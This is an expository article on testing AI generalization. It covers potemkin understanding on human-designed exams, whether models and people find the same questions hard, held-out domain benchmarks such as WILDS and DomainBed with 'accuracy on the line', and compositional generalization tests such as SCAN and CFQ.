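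The exam results can't show whether these models are safe on truly easy questions. The published error rates leave out the two-point questions, which are generally the easiest, and the category that Park and colleagues call "easy" includes questions that half the examinees got wrong.

In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) tested 39 configurations of models from the Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini families on 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players make words from seven letters. They compared the results with those of 10,000 human solvers per puzzle. The models tended to do worse on words that more people missed, with rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.42. But 94% to 98% of the configurations missed "data", "loll" and "acai", which 83% to 91% of people found.

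Thirty of the 39 configurations were Qwen3 models, which did much worse than the other two families. But with a miss rate of 94%, only two configurations can have found the word, so most of the nine Claude and GPT-5-mini configurations must have missed it too. Some solvers used the game's built-in hints, which may have inflated the human success rates, but hints are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

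### Exams designed for people

The failures on "data" and "mummy" are a problem for anyone who uses a human exam to test a model. A keystone is the minimal set of questions that exposes every human misunderstanding of a concept, but it may not expose the misunderstandings a model has.

Let M be the set of interpretations that a language model might hold, and H, as before, the set that people hold. Mancoridis and colleagues show that a keystone is a valid test for models if M = H. A weaker condition is enough: if every member of M is in H, a model that answers the whole keystone correctly must hold the correct interpretation. The researchers use the term "potemkin understanding", after the legendary villages that were only façades, for cases where a model passes a keystone without holding the correct interpretation.

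The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone, then asked the models to apply the concept. To avoid answers the models had already seen, they used poems from recent competitions and recruited economics PhD students to write the game theory examples.

The "potemkin rate" is the share of classification, generation or editing tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, where guessing gets half the answers right, the researchers double the rate so that guessing scores 1. On generation, the rate ranged from 0.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.62 for Qwen2-VL. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven tested, had the lowest rate on classification (0.47, compared with 0.55 overall) but tied for the highest on editing (0.52).

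Few teachers would rely on a single definition as an exam, so Mancoridis and colleagues simulated longer exams that also required correct classifications. Models that passed these exams were only modestly more likely to get ten further classifications right.

A more serious problem is that no people took the test. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy may still fail to recognize it in a Reddit post, so people presumably also show some gap between defining a concept and applying it. The experiment measures this gap in models, but not how much larger it is than in people.

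Other evidence also suggests that some failures don't come from the kind of consistent misunderstanding a person might have. The researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether it was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04, so this form of incoherence may be mostly a problem of older models.

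A broader automatic test gave less encouraging results. Each model wrote and answered new questions related to one it had got right, then graded its own answers. The potemkin rate, again scaled so that guessing scores 1, was 0.66 for o3-mini and 0.50 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o.

Human exams have another limitation as tests of models. Examiners have little reason to include questions that almost every candidate would get right, because these don't help them tell candidates apart. But users are least likely to check a model's answers to these questions, so the model's error rate on them is the most important one, and a high exam score doesn't measure it.

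### Evidence that people and models struggle with the same things

Some recent studies find closer agreement between people and models. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and eight models short stories with a missing middle and asked which of two explanations fit better. People chose correctly 82.5% of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but 47.8% of the time on items it got wrong. Across the 160 items, the share of models that answered correctly correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did.

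This evidence of concordance is real but limited. The averages imply that DeepSeek-R1 got only about 17 items wrong. People did no better than guessing on those, as we would expect if some had no clear right answer. In that case, the agreement would partly reflect flaws in the items rather than a shared weakness. The figures also don't include DeepSeek-R1's error rate on the items that nearly everyone got right, which a user who skips checking easy items needs to know.

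In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) found similar agreement on a task with no right answers. He showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a rule against hate speech. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, people couldn't simply pick the one with the more offensive word, and they took 31% longer to decide. The models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer on these pairs.

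For individual decisions, the correlation between people's response times and the length of the models' reasoning was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging removes the noise of individual readers, so the higher correlation is better evidence that the models respond to the same features of the task as people do. But the lower correlation is closer to what a moderator faces when deciding whether to check one particular answer.

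Davidson's study measures effort rather than error. A model could reason longest about the cases people find hardest and still make mistakes on easy ones. His results do support sending cases with unusually long reasoning to a human reviewer.

How closely models and people agree on what is difficult probably depends on the task. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) summarizes studies in which models preserved much of the human ordering of difficulty, though how much varied widely between subjects and tests. In automated grading of short answers, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that items that human graders disagreed on weren't necessarily hard for models, and that models could struggle with items that people graded consistently. A user therefore can't take agreement on one task as evidence of agreement on another.

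### Learning a different pattern

Concordance makes people's existing expectations roughly right, but it isn't strictly necessary, because people can also learn to predict a system that fails in unfamiliar ways. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues suggests that they may learn quickly when the pattern is easy to see.

Users can learn a pattern of failures only if they can recognize it in the question. A Spelling Bee player, for example, could learn that models miss common words with unusual spellings. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that gets "3913 + 92 =" right but "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. A user couldn't learn much from that unless the same thing happened with other sums.

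People's expectations about where a system fails also need to hold when they switch models. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compared which commonsense questions 12 models got wrong. Weaker open models tended to fail on the same questions, but the five pairs with the least similar errors all included Claude Opus 4.7. Someone who had learned another model's weaknesses would have to learn this one's separately.

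Finally, users need to see the errors, but they won't if they habitually trust answers to easy questions. If a system gets 2% of easy questions wrong, a user would have to check about 150 answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error. Errors on easy questions are therefore the most dangerous to users and also the hardest to discover through ordinary use, so someone has to test for them deliberately.

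### Testing the answers nobody would check

The following procedure combines the methods above:

1. Collect questions that people actually give the system, including ones too trivial for an exam.
2. Before showing any answers, ask people like the intended users how many people in 100 would get each question wrong, and whether they would check the system's answer.
3. Give the system each question in several wordings, and grade the answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant.
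4. Sort the questions by difficulty, divide them into equal groups and plot the error rate of each group.
5. Report the error rate among the questions that people would not check, alongside the overall accuracy.

Asking a language model to rate the difficulty in the second step saves money, but the ratings can be inaccurate. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that GPT-5's estimates of how hard students would find questions had a correlation of only 0.34 with the students' results, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. Models also can't reliably identify what is hard for themselves. In an experiment with a graduate economics exam, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models could identify the very hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their own success.

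Avoidant answers should be counted separately because a user who gets "I don't know" in reply to an easy question loses some time but isn't misled. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) accordingly defines a "safe operating area" as a range of easy questions for which users can rely on getting either a correct answer or an admission of ignorance.

Such an area exists only if the left end of the curve is close to zero. A curve can rise without meeting that condition, as it does for the model that falls steadily from 70% to 10%. How close to zero the left end must be depends on how serious an error would be and on how many answers people will accept without checking.

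The final error rate also needs a confidence interval, since it may be based on very few mistakes. If people would leave 300 questions unchecked and the system gets three of them wrong, its error rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. This calculation assumes one answer per question. If researchers ask each question in 15 wordings, they can't treat the 4,500 answers as independent, because a system that fails on one wording is more likely to fail on the others.

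## Testing on data from places, times and sources held out of training

People who have seen a system work well in one hospital usually expect it to work in the next one. The questions they already give it can't show whether they are right. Researchers can test this by keeping all the data from some hospitals out of training and scoring the system on that data, and they can do the same with countries, years or cameras. The result depends heavily on how they build the test.

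### From split to score

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets for tests of this kind. Each example belongs to a domain d, which is the group it comes from, such as a hospital or a camera. If P_d is the distribution of cases in domain d, and q_d is that domain's share of the training data, the training distribution is

Σ q_d P_d,

summed over all domains. The test distribution has the same form with different shares. In domain generalization, no test domain appears in the training data at all. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training, but the proportions change.

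A change in the proportions of groups in the data can change a model's accuracy a lot by itself. Suppose a model gets 90% right in a group that supplies 95% of the training data, and 40% right in a group that supplies the other 5%. Its average accuracy is 87.5% on data with the same proportions, but 65% if the two groups are equally common where people use the model.

FMoW-WILDS, one of the ten datasets, combines both kinds of shift. It contains 523,846 satellite images, and the model has to identify how people use the land, for example as a school or a shopping mall. A test on it goes as follows:

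1. Choose what will differ. Here it is the year and the region of the world. A good choice is something that users would assume makes no difference.
2. Hold out whole groups. Models train on images from 2002 to 2013 and take the test on images from 2016 to 2018. All the regions appear in both sets.
3. Choose the final model without looking at the test years. The years in between can supply images for this.
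4. Score each region separately and report the worst. In an example from Koh and colleagues, accuracy is 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so the score is 32.8%.

Holding out whole groups matters because examples from the same group share irrelevant details. Photographs from one wildlife camera have the same background, so if a random split puts some in the training set and some in the test set, a model can do well by recognizing the background. Such leaks are easy to miss. In Rotated MNIST, a popular test, models are trained on handwritten digits at some angles and tested on digits at another. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits to every angle, so each test digit also appears in the training set at other angles. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) instead uses different digits for each angle.

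The number of held-out groups usually limits a test more than the number of examples does. Camelyon17-WILDS, a tumor-detection dataset, has 455,954 tissue images from only five hospitals, and its test uses one hospital that is missing from training. The test can measure accuracy at that hospital very precisely, but one hospital is a poor sample of all the others where someone might use the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) therefore recommends testing on several held-out domains.

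WILDS also can't show how often a change of place or time substantially lowers accuracy, because Koh and colleagues picked shifts that have this effect. They left out shifts without it, including a change of location for models that recognize objects on the road.

### Harder data or failed transfer

If a model gets 93% of cases right at familiar hospitals and 75% at a new one, it may have failed to transfer, or the new hospital's cases may just be harder. To find out, researchers can train a second model on cases from the new hospital and test both models on further cases from there. Suppose this control gets 85% right. The drop of 18 points then has two parts:

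93 − 75 = (93 − 85) + (85 − 75).

The first part, 8 points, reflects harder cases. The second, 10 points, reflects a failure to transfer.

This calculation depends on the quality of the control. If the new hospital supplies few cases for training, the control will be weak and the failure to transfer will look too small. A control can also score too well. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), researchers planted a spurious correlation in medical data, and a control trained on the test environment did exceptionally well by relying entirely on that correlation. That control would have transferred very poorly, so comparing other models with it exaggerates their failure.

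The 22.5-point difference between the Americas and Africa needs a control too. African images might be harder to classify, or the training data might contain too few of them. Training a model on equal numbers of images from both regions would help distinguish these explanations.

### Choosing the model without looking

Researchers typically train many versions of a model with different settings and keep one. In an ordinary test, they keep the version that does best on spare examples from the same distribution as the test. Here they can't, because the held-out groups are off limits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three ways to choose:

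- Training-domain validation: set aside some examples from each training group and keep the version that does best on them. This assumes the new group is much like the old ones.
- Leave-one-domain-out: hold out each training group in turn, find the settings that do best on the missing group on average, and retrain with them on all the training groups. This assumes the old and new groups come from the same wider population of groups.
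- Oracle selection: keep the version that does best on examples from the test group. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report results for this method but don't consider it a valid benchmark, because it uses data that the test is supposed to withhold.

How a researcher chooses which version of a model to report can easily matter more than the training method. Suppose she trains 20 versions, and their accuracies on the held-out group vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points. A version chosen without looking at these accuracies will get 80% on average, but the best of the 20 will get about 85.6%. If she uses held-out accuracy to pick her own method's version but not her competitor's, she can report a gain of more than five points even when the two methods are equally good.

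Actual variation can be much larger. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that on Camelyon17, models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at the new one. Choosing among these models by their accuracy at familiar hospitals would leave accuracy at the new one mostly to luck.

To compare methods fairly, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets with shared procedures for training and selection. They trained 45,900 networks using nine methods. One was empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way of training, which pools the data from all the groups and minimizes the average error. Several of the others were designed to find patterns that hold in every group. When carefully implemented, ERM matched or beat the best published results.

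On PACS, for example, models train on three of four picture styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and are tested on the fourth. ERM averaged 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. Some of this lead probably came from using a larger network than most earlier PACS studies did. But this supports the main point, since a larger network improved accuracy at least as much as a specialized method did. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent test procedures.

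Newer methods have done somewhat better on PACS. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists an average of 83.8% for ERM and 87.3% for GMoE, the best method in its comparison. On sketches, however, ERM got 77.1% and GMoE 76.7%, so switching to GMoE would not have helped someone who needed a model for sketches.

### Accuracy on the line

If accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data, people could infer a good deal about a new model without testing it in every new place. Miller and colleagues looked for this relationship by training more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to modern neural networks. For each distribution shift, they plotted every model's in-distribution accuracy against its out-of-distribution accuracy. On many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern known as "accuracy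 on the line".

The line is straightest on a probit scale. This replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches out the differences near 100%, where a gain of a few points can remove most of the remaining errors. The line then has the form

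Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b,

where researchers estimate a and b from the models they have tested. The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line explains, for some of the shifts. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs.

| Training data | OOD test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the dataset | 0.997 |
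| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the dataset | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects (computer-generated images) | Changed lighting and textures | 0.975 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (wildlife photographs), after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, without pretraining | New cameras | 0.536 |

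Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data typically moved it along the line. Pretraining on other data sometimes moved models off the line. On iWildCam, for example, pretrained models followed a separate line. There was no clear line for Camelyon17 or for CIFAR-10 photographs with added random noise.

A high R² doesn't mean models transfer well, because every model could lose 20 points and still lie exactly on a line. R² also tends to be higher when the models differ widely in quality, as these did. For someone choosing among five good models with similar in-distribution scores, the line may be little help in predicting which will do best in a new place. The line reduces the need for testing in new places but doesn't remove it, because drawing it requires OOD results from other models.

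Effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy the line predicts. Suppose the line for some shift has slope a = 0.8 and intercept b = −0.4. Model A's in-distribution accuracy is 90%, which is Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28 on the probit scale. The line predicts 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.4 = 0.63 on that scale, or an OOD accuracy of 73.4%. If model A actually gets 80%, its effective robustness is 6.6 percentage points.

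Suppose model B has an in-distribution accuracy of 95% and an out-of-distribution accuracy of 82%. The line predicts 82%, so B's effective robustness is zero. A researcher looking for better ways to train models should study A, because something other than its in-distribution accuracy helped it transfer, but a user who only wants correct answers in the new place should choose B.

### How the line can reverse

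On some data, models that do better on familiar cases do worse on unfamiliar ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this pattern by combining wrong labels with a spurious feature. In one experiment, models had to judge whether a handwritten digit was less than five. The researchers colored the digits so that color partly predicted the label, made some of the training labels wrong, and trained the models to fit every training example, including the mislabeled ones. In the test data, the labels were right and color was less closely tied to them. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower out-of-distribution accuracy when many were.

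They found the same pattern in more than 400 models trained on a version of FMoW in which the region partly predicted the label. The relation was negative when they corrupted labels with a probability of 50% and the models fit all of them. It was positive when they left the labels alone. It was also positive, though weaker, when they kept the noise but used measures such as early stopping to prevent the models from fitting every wrong label.

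To fit a wrong label, a model has to use details that are irrelevant to the right answer. These details do limited harm on familiar data, but a shift can change many of them at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and answer "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose the total for a "yes" is at most C. The classifier uses k irrelevant features with weights between τ and M in size, and the shift lowers the total by at least γ, on average, per unit of weight on them. The expected reduction is then at least kτγ. If this is at least C, and σ measures how much the shift in each feature varies, the probability that the shift turns the "yes" into a "no" is at least

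1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

For example, let τ and M both be 0.1, γ be 0.5, σ be 1 and C be 2. The lower bound is 0 if the classifier uses 40 irrelevant features, 57% if it uses 60 and 99% if it uses 100.

This also explains why more data may not help. A larger dataset with the same rate of wrong labels contains more of them, and a model that memorizes them all will rely on more irrelevant features. In the researchers' simulations with wrong labels, adding data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

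A 50% corruption rate is extreme, and the reversal occurred only when models fit all the wrong labels. Language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only a few times, so they probably fit a smaller share of its errors. Fine-tuning a model for many passes over a small, carelessly labeled dataset is closer to the experiment's conditions.

### Tests that miss spurious features

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't show that harmful reliance on spurious features is rare. If such reliance were common, we might expect many models with high in-distribution accuracy to do badly out of distribution, but they argue that most of the benchmarks don't contain the shifts that would expose the problem.

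Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem using photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. Suppose one model judges by the animal's shape and is right 85% of the time everywhere, while another judges only by the background. If the background matches the animal in 95% of the training photographs and 90% of the photographs from a new country, the second model scores higher on both sets and seems to generalize. This out-of-distribution test reveals the second model's reliance on the background only if the match rate falls below 85%. At a zoo where the rate is 30%, the second model is wrong about 70% of the animals.

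Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line should disappear under those conditions. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives an earlier version of the conditions, in which the spurious correlation has to reverse or become weak enough in the new data. When Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets, most still showed accuracy on the line. They suggest building better tests from natural disruptions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

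*Spawrious* (2023) points out that in FMoW-WILDS, for example, the mix of labels differs between African and other regions, but the test mainly moves to later years and doesn't reverse the correlations in the training data. The test in the clinical study with the planted correlation did reverse it. When the correlation was extreme, ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Specialized methods beat ERM in that case, but still did much worse than a model that ignored the correlation would have.

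Despite this criticism, FMoW-WILDS is useful to someone who wants to classify next year's satellite images. A model's score on later years is good evidence of how accurate it will be on those images, whichever features it uses. But the same score is poor evidence of its accuracy in a place where the old correlations no longer hold. More generally, *OoD Bench* (Ye, 2022) found that a method that does well on one kind of shift can do badly on another.

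Averages can also hide the problem within a single test. Suppose a test has 1,000 images, and a weak model gets 60% right on both a set of 450 and the remaining 550. A stronger model gets 90% on the 450 but only 50% on the 550. Its average is 68%, so it looks better overall even though it does worse on more than half of the images. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called OODSelect to find such subsets. In widely used benchmarks, it found groups of similar examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set.

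Reporting results for the worst region, as FMoW-WILDS does, reveals failures only in groups that someone has labeled, while OODSelect can also find unlabeled groups. But a search through thousands of examples will find some bad subsets by chance, so researchers should confirm each one on models not used in the search.

### Held-out data and current models

Most of these results come from image classifiers trained on a single dataset, and nearly all of those classifiers are now old. Held-out tests are harder to apply to large pretrained models, which may already have been trained on similar data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard benchmarks weren't well separated, and that CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, was highly accurate on them without further training. The paper suggests contamination as a possible reason. If a developer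 doesn't disclose a model's training data, researchers can't be sure that test data was held out of any training except their own.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that use a language model's internal signals to detect malicious prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers scored 8.4 percentage points lower when whole datasets were held out of training. The researchers tried seven standard remedies, one of them on the larger Gemma-3-27B, and the effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. They think the remedies failed because the signals that identify a prompt's source overlap with those that identify malice, so removing the source signals also damages the malice signals. They didn't try every setting, so better tuning might help somewhat.

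### Holding out more and more

A single held-out set tests whether a system works under one change, but a collaborator often wants to know how much her work can differ from familiar cases before the system fails. Researchers can test this with graded hold-outs, which remove successively larger units of data from training.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StrategyBench*, provide suitable material for language models. They selected 44 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection, and the tasks contain 356 subtasks. They sorted the tasks into six categories: numerical, logic, language, spatial, procedural and induction. One model sees a few solved examples and writes a general strategy, and a model then uses the strategy to answer new questions. The structure allows four levels of test:

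| Held out of training | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Questions only | New sums, after training on other three-digit additions |
| A subtask | Three-digit addition, after training on other arithmetic |
| A task | All arithmetic, after training on other numerical tasks |
| A category | All numerical tasks, after training on the other five categories |

If accuracy held up on new subtasks but fell sharply on new tasks, a user would know to check the system's work whenever she gave it a new kind of problem. Tan and colleagues use a coarser split. Their in-distribution questions come from the same subtasks as the training data, and their out-of-distribution (OOD) questions differ clearly in source, format or required ability. They report one set of OOD scores, so readers can't tell which of these differences matters most.

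Tests like these also need a control, because the held-out questions may be easier or harder than the rest. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used StrategyBench to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write better strategies. They report these accuracies:

| Qwen3-4B | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, answering directly from examples | 29.3% | 53.3% |
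| Before training, writing a strategy first | 30.0% | 38.3% |
| After training, writing a strategy first | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The out-of-distribution questions were easier for this model to begin with, so the last row alone overstates transfer by making it look almost perfect. The trained method gained 35.3 points over answering directly in distribution, but only 9.7 out of distribution. Compared with writing a strategy before training, it gained 34.7 points in distribution and 24.7 out of distribution.

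Both comparisons are legitimate. The second measures how much of the learned skill carried over, about 70%. The first measures how much a user gains over just showing the model some examples, and for unfamiliar tasks that gain is much smaller.

A correction for difficulty that works for one model may not work for another. GPT-5, which didn't receive this training, got 80.3% on the in-distribution questions and 73.7% on the OOD ones when it answered directly. The OOD questions were therefore somewhat harder for GPT-5, whereas they were much easier for the untrained Qwen3-4B. Researchers need to measure how hard both sets are for each model before training it.

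Testers also need to check what a test set contains. Tan and colleagues intended BIG-Bench Hard as a further out-of-distribution test and say they excluded direct overlap with the training tasks. Training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on it from 35.6% to 82.2%, a larger gain than on the in-distribution questions. But Wang and colleagues classify two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "movie recommendation" and "penguins in a table", as in-distribution. If the version Tan and colleagues used included those tasks, some of the gain came from familiar tasks.

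## Testing new combinations of familiar parts

Someone who can jump and knows what "twice" means can jump twice on request without having practiced it. People expect much the same of an AI system that has handled both words correctly, so they seldom check whether it can handle them together. Researchers test this expectation by leaving some combinations out of the training data, then testing the system on them. Every part of a test case still appears somewhere in the training data.

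In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this expectation into an argument about the mind. Human thought has a property called systematicity: anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A mind that builds thoughts out of parts according to rules must have this property, because the same parts and rules produce both sentences. A neural network that learns associations might handle one sentence and not the other, and it would handle both only if its training happened to produce that result. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such networks are poor models of the mind.

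Even if they were right that a network could lack systematicity, it takes an experiment to find out whether a particular network does.

### Jumping twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a small artificial language called SCAN for this purpose. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, and a neural network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump", "walk", "run" and "look" name one action each. "Jump left" means turn left and then jump, "jump opposite left" means turn left twice and then jump, and "jump around left" means turn left and then jump, with both actions repeated four times. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat a command, while "and" and "after" join two commands. So "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes "turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk".

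Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent network, a type that reads a command one word at a time. They held out different commands in different experiments:

| Held out of training | Accuracy of the best design |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that take more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Every longer command containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every longer command containing "jump" | 1.2% |

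The random split is easier than it looks. One network got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands, but most commands consist of two shorter ones joined together, so the network only had to join parts it had already seen. Even when the researchers trained on just 2% of the commands, every shorter command in the test had also appeared in training, eight times on average.

The network's results for "jump" and "turn left" were very different, although each appeared in training only as a complete command. This is probably because left turns also occurred in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network could learn how a left turn fits into a longer sequence, while a jump never appeared next to any other action.

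Even networks that did well made odd errors. One translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". A person who had watched it succeed on the longer command would have no reason to check the shorter one. All 45 of the network's errors came from joining "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command, although it translated each correctly on its own.

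Lake and Baroni found the same weakness in a small English-to-French translation network. They added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" and its translation to the training data, then tested eight sentences such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". The network translated one correctly, compared with all eight when the word was "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

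### Keeping the parts and changing the combinations

These networks are long obsolete, but Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also did badly on early tests of this kind. COGS, a 2020 dataset by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, tests whether a model can translate English sentences into logical formulas. In some test sentences, a noun that appeared only as a subject in training appears as an object. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, report that Transformers got 96% to 99% right on ordinary COGS test sentences and 16% to 35% on those requiring generalization.

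Researchers picked the held-out combinations in SCAN and COGS by hand, which makes it hard to say how new the test cases are. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. They call the basic parts "atoms" and the combinations "compounds". In "Who directed Inception?", the atoms are the verb, the film and the question pattern, and "Who directed [film]?" is a compound. A good test keeps atom frequencies nearly the same in the training and test data and makes compound frequencies as different as possible. If the atom frequencies differed too, a low score might only mean that the model didn't know the words.

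Let p be the share of an atom or compound in the training data and q its share in the test data. The divergence between the two sets is

D = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α),

summed over all atoms or all compounds. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

The small value for compounds makes it matter much more whether a combination occurs in training at all than how often it does. Suppose there are two verbs, "direct" and "produce", and two patterns, "Who [verb] [film]?" and "Did [person] [verb] [film]?". Half of the test questions ask who produced a film, and half ask whether someone directed one. In training, these two combinations together make up only a small share s of the questions, split equally, and the other two combinations equally make up the rest. Each verb and each pattern then accounts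 for half of the questions in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. The compound divergence is

1 − 2 (s/2)^0.1 (1/2)^0.9 = 1 − s^0.1.

Compound divergence is 1 if the test combinations never occur in training, and 0.37 if they make up 1% of the training questions. With α at 0.5, the second figure would have been 0.90, even though the model had seen examples of everything in the test.

Keysers and colleagues applied the method to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, many about films. A program generated the questions from rules, and the model has to translate each one into a database query. Because the program recorded which rules it used, the researchers could count every atom and a large sample of the compounds. An algorithm then assigned questions to the training or test set one at a time until the compound divergence was about 0.7 and the atom divergence was no more than 0.02.

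The three types of network they tested answered 97.4% to 98.5% of questions correctly on a random split, but only 14.9% to 18.9% on these splits, even after training on about 96,000 questions. Compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length explained 11% to 22%. By this measure, one split was a weak test because its compound divergence was only 0.008, even though no answer pattern occurred in both the training and test sets.

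The most common error was leaving something out. For the question "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a name, the best network wrote a query that omitted "female". Such errors are dangerous to users because the query still looks sensible and may even return the right person.

The method requires a complete list of atoms and the rules for combining them. Nobody has such a list for requests in ordinary English, so we can't calculate, for example, how far a lawyer's next question diverges from her earlier ones.

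New combinations are also only part of what people expect from a system that understands how parts fit together. Dieuwke Hupkes, who later led the review of 449 generalization papers, and three colleagues divided the matter into five tests in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019):

- Systematicity: can the model recombine known parts and rules? The "jump" split tests this.
- Productivity: can it handle cases longer than any in training? The length split tests this.
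- Substitutivity: does its answer stay the same when a synonym replaces a word?
- Localism: does it work out the meaning of a phrase from the phrase's own parts, whatever surrounds it? For example, 2 + 3 should come to 5 inside any longer sum in brackets.
- Overgeneralization: does it apply a rule to the exceptions? A trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat isn't.

### When the examples allow another reading

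A model can fail one of these tests by following a different rule that fits its training data equally well. Let S be the training examples and H the set of rules that a reasonable learner would consider. The examples determine the answer to a new case x if every rule in H that fits S gives the same answer for x. If these rules give different answers, a "wrong" answer may be a reasonable alternative reading of the examples.

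If H, the set of candidate rules, contains every possible rule, the examples can't determine the right answer to the next case, because some rule will always fit them perfectly and treat that case bizarrely. Every test of compositional generalization therefore relies on an assumption about which rules are reasonable, just as an exam relies on an assumption about which misunderstandings candidates might have.

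The "jump" split is a doubtful case. Its training data contain thousands of commands in which "walk", "run" and "look" combine with other words, and none in which "jump" does. A learner could conclude that "jump" is a different sort of word, like "goodbye", which we can't combine with "around left". *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) argues that the networks fail because they have memorized real biases in the training set. Lake and Baroni concede that the test may be too opaque for a computational model, although they suspect people would pass it.

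They therefore added a few longer commands containing "jump" to the training data, so that failures could no longer be explained by the word never appearing in combination. The best network got 38.3% of the remaining "jump" commands right after seeing eight such examples, 77.8% after 16 and 88.4% after 32. The 38.3% is better evidence against systematicity than the original 1.2%, because the training data now included examples of "jump" behaving at least somewhat like "walk". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up that Baroni co-wrote, held out combinations such as "jump around right", whose words appeared in other combinations during training. Recurrent networks generalized to a considerable degree, but the researchers still concluded that these networks don't learn compositionally.

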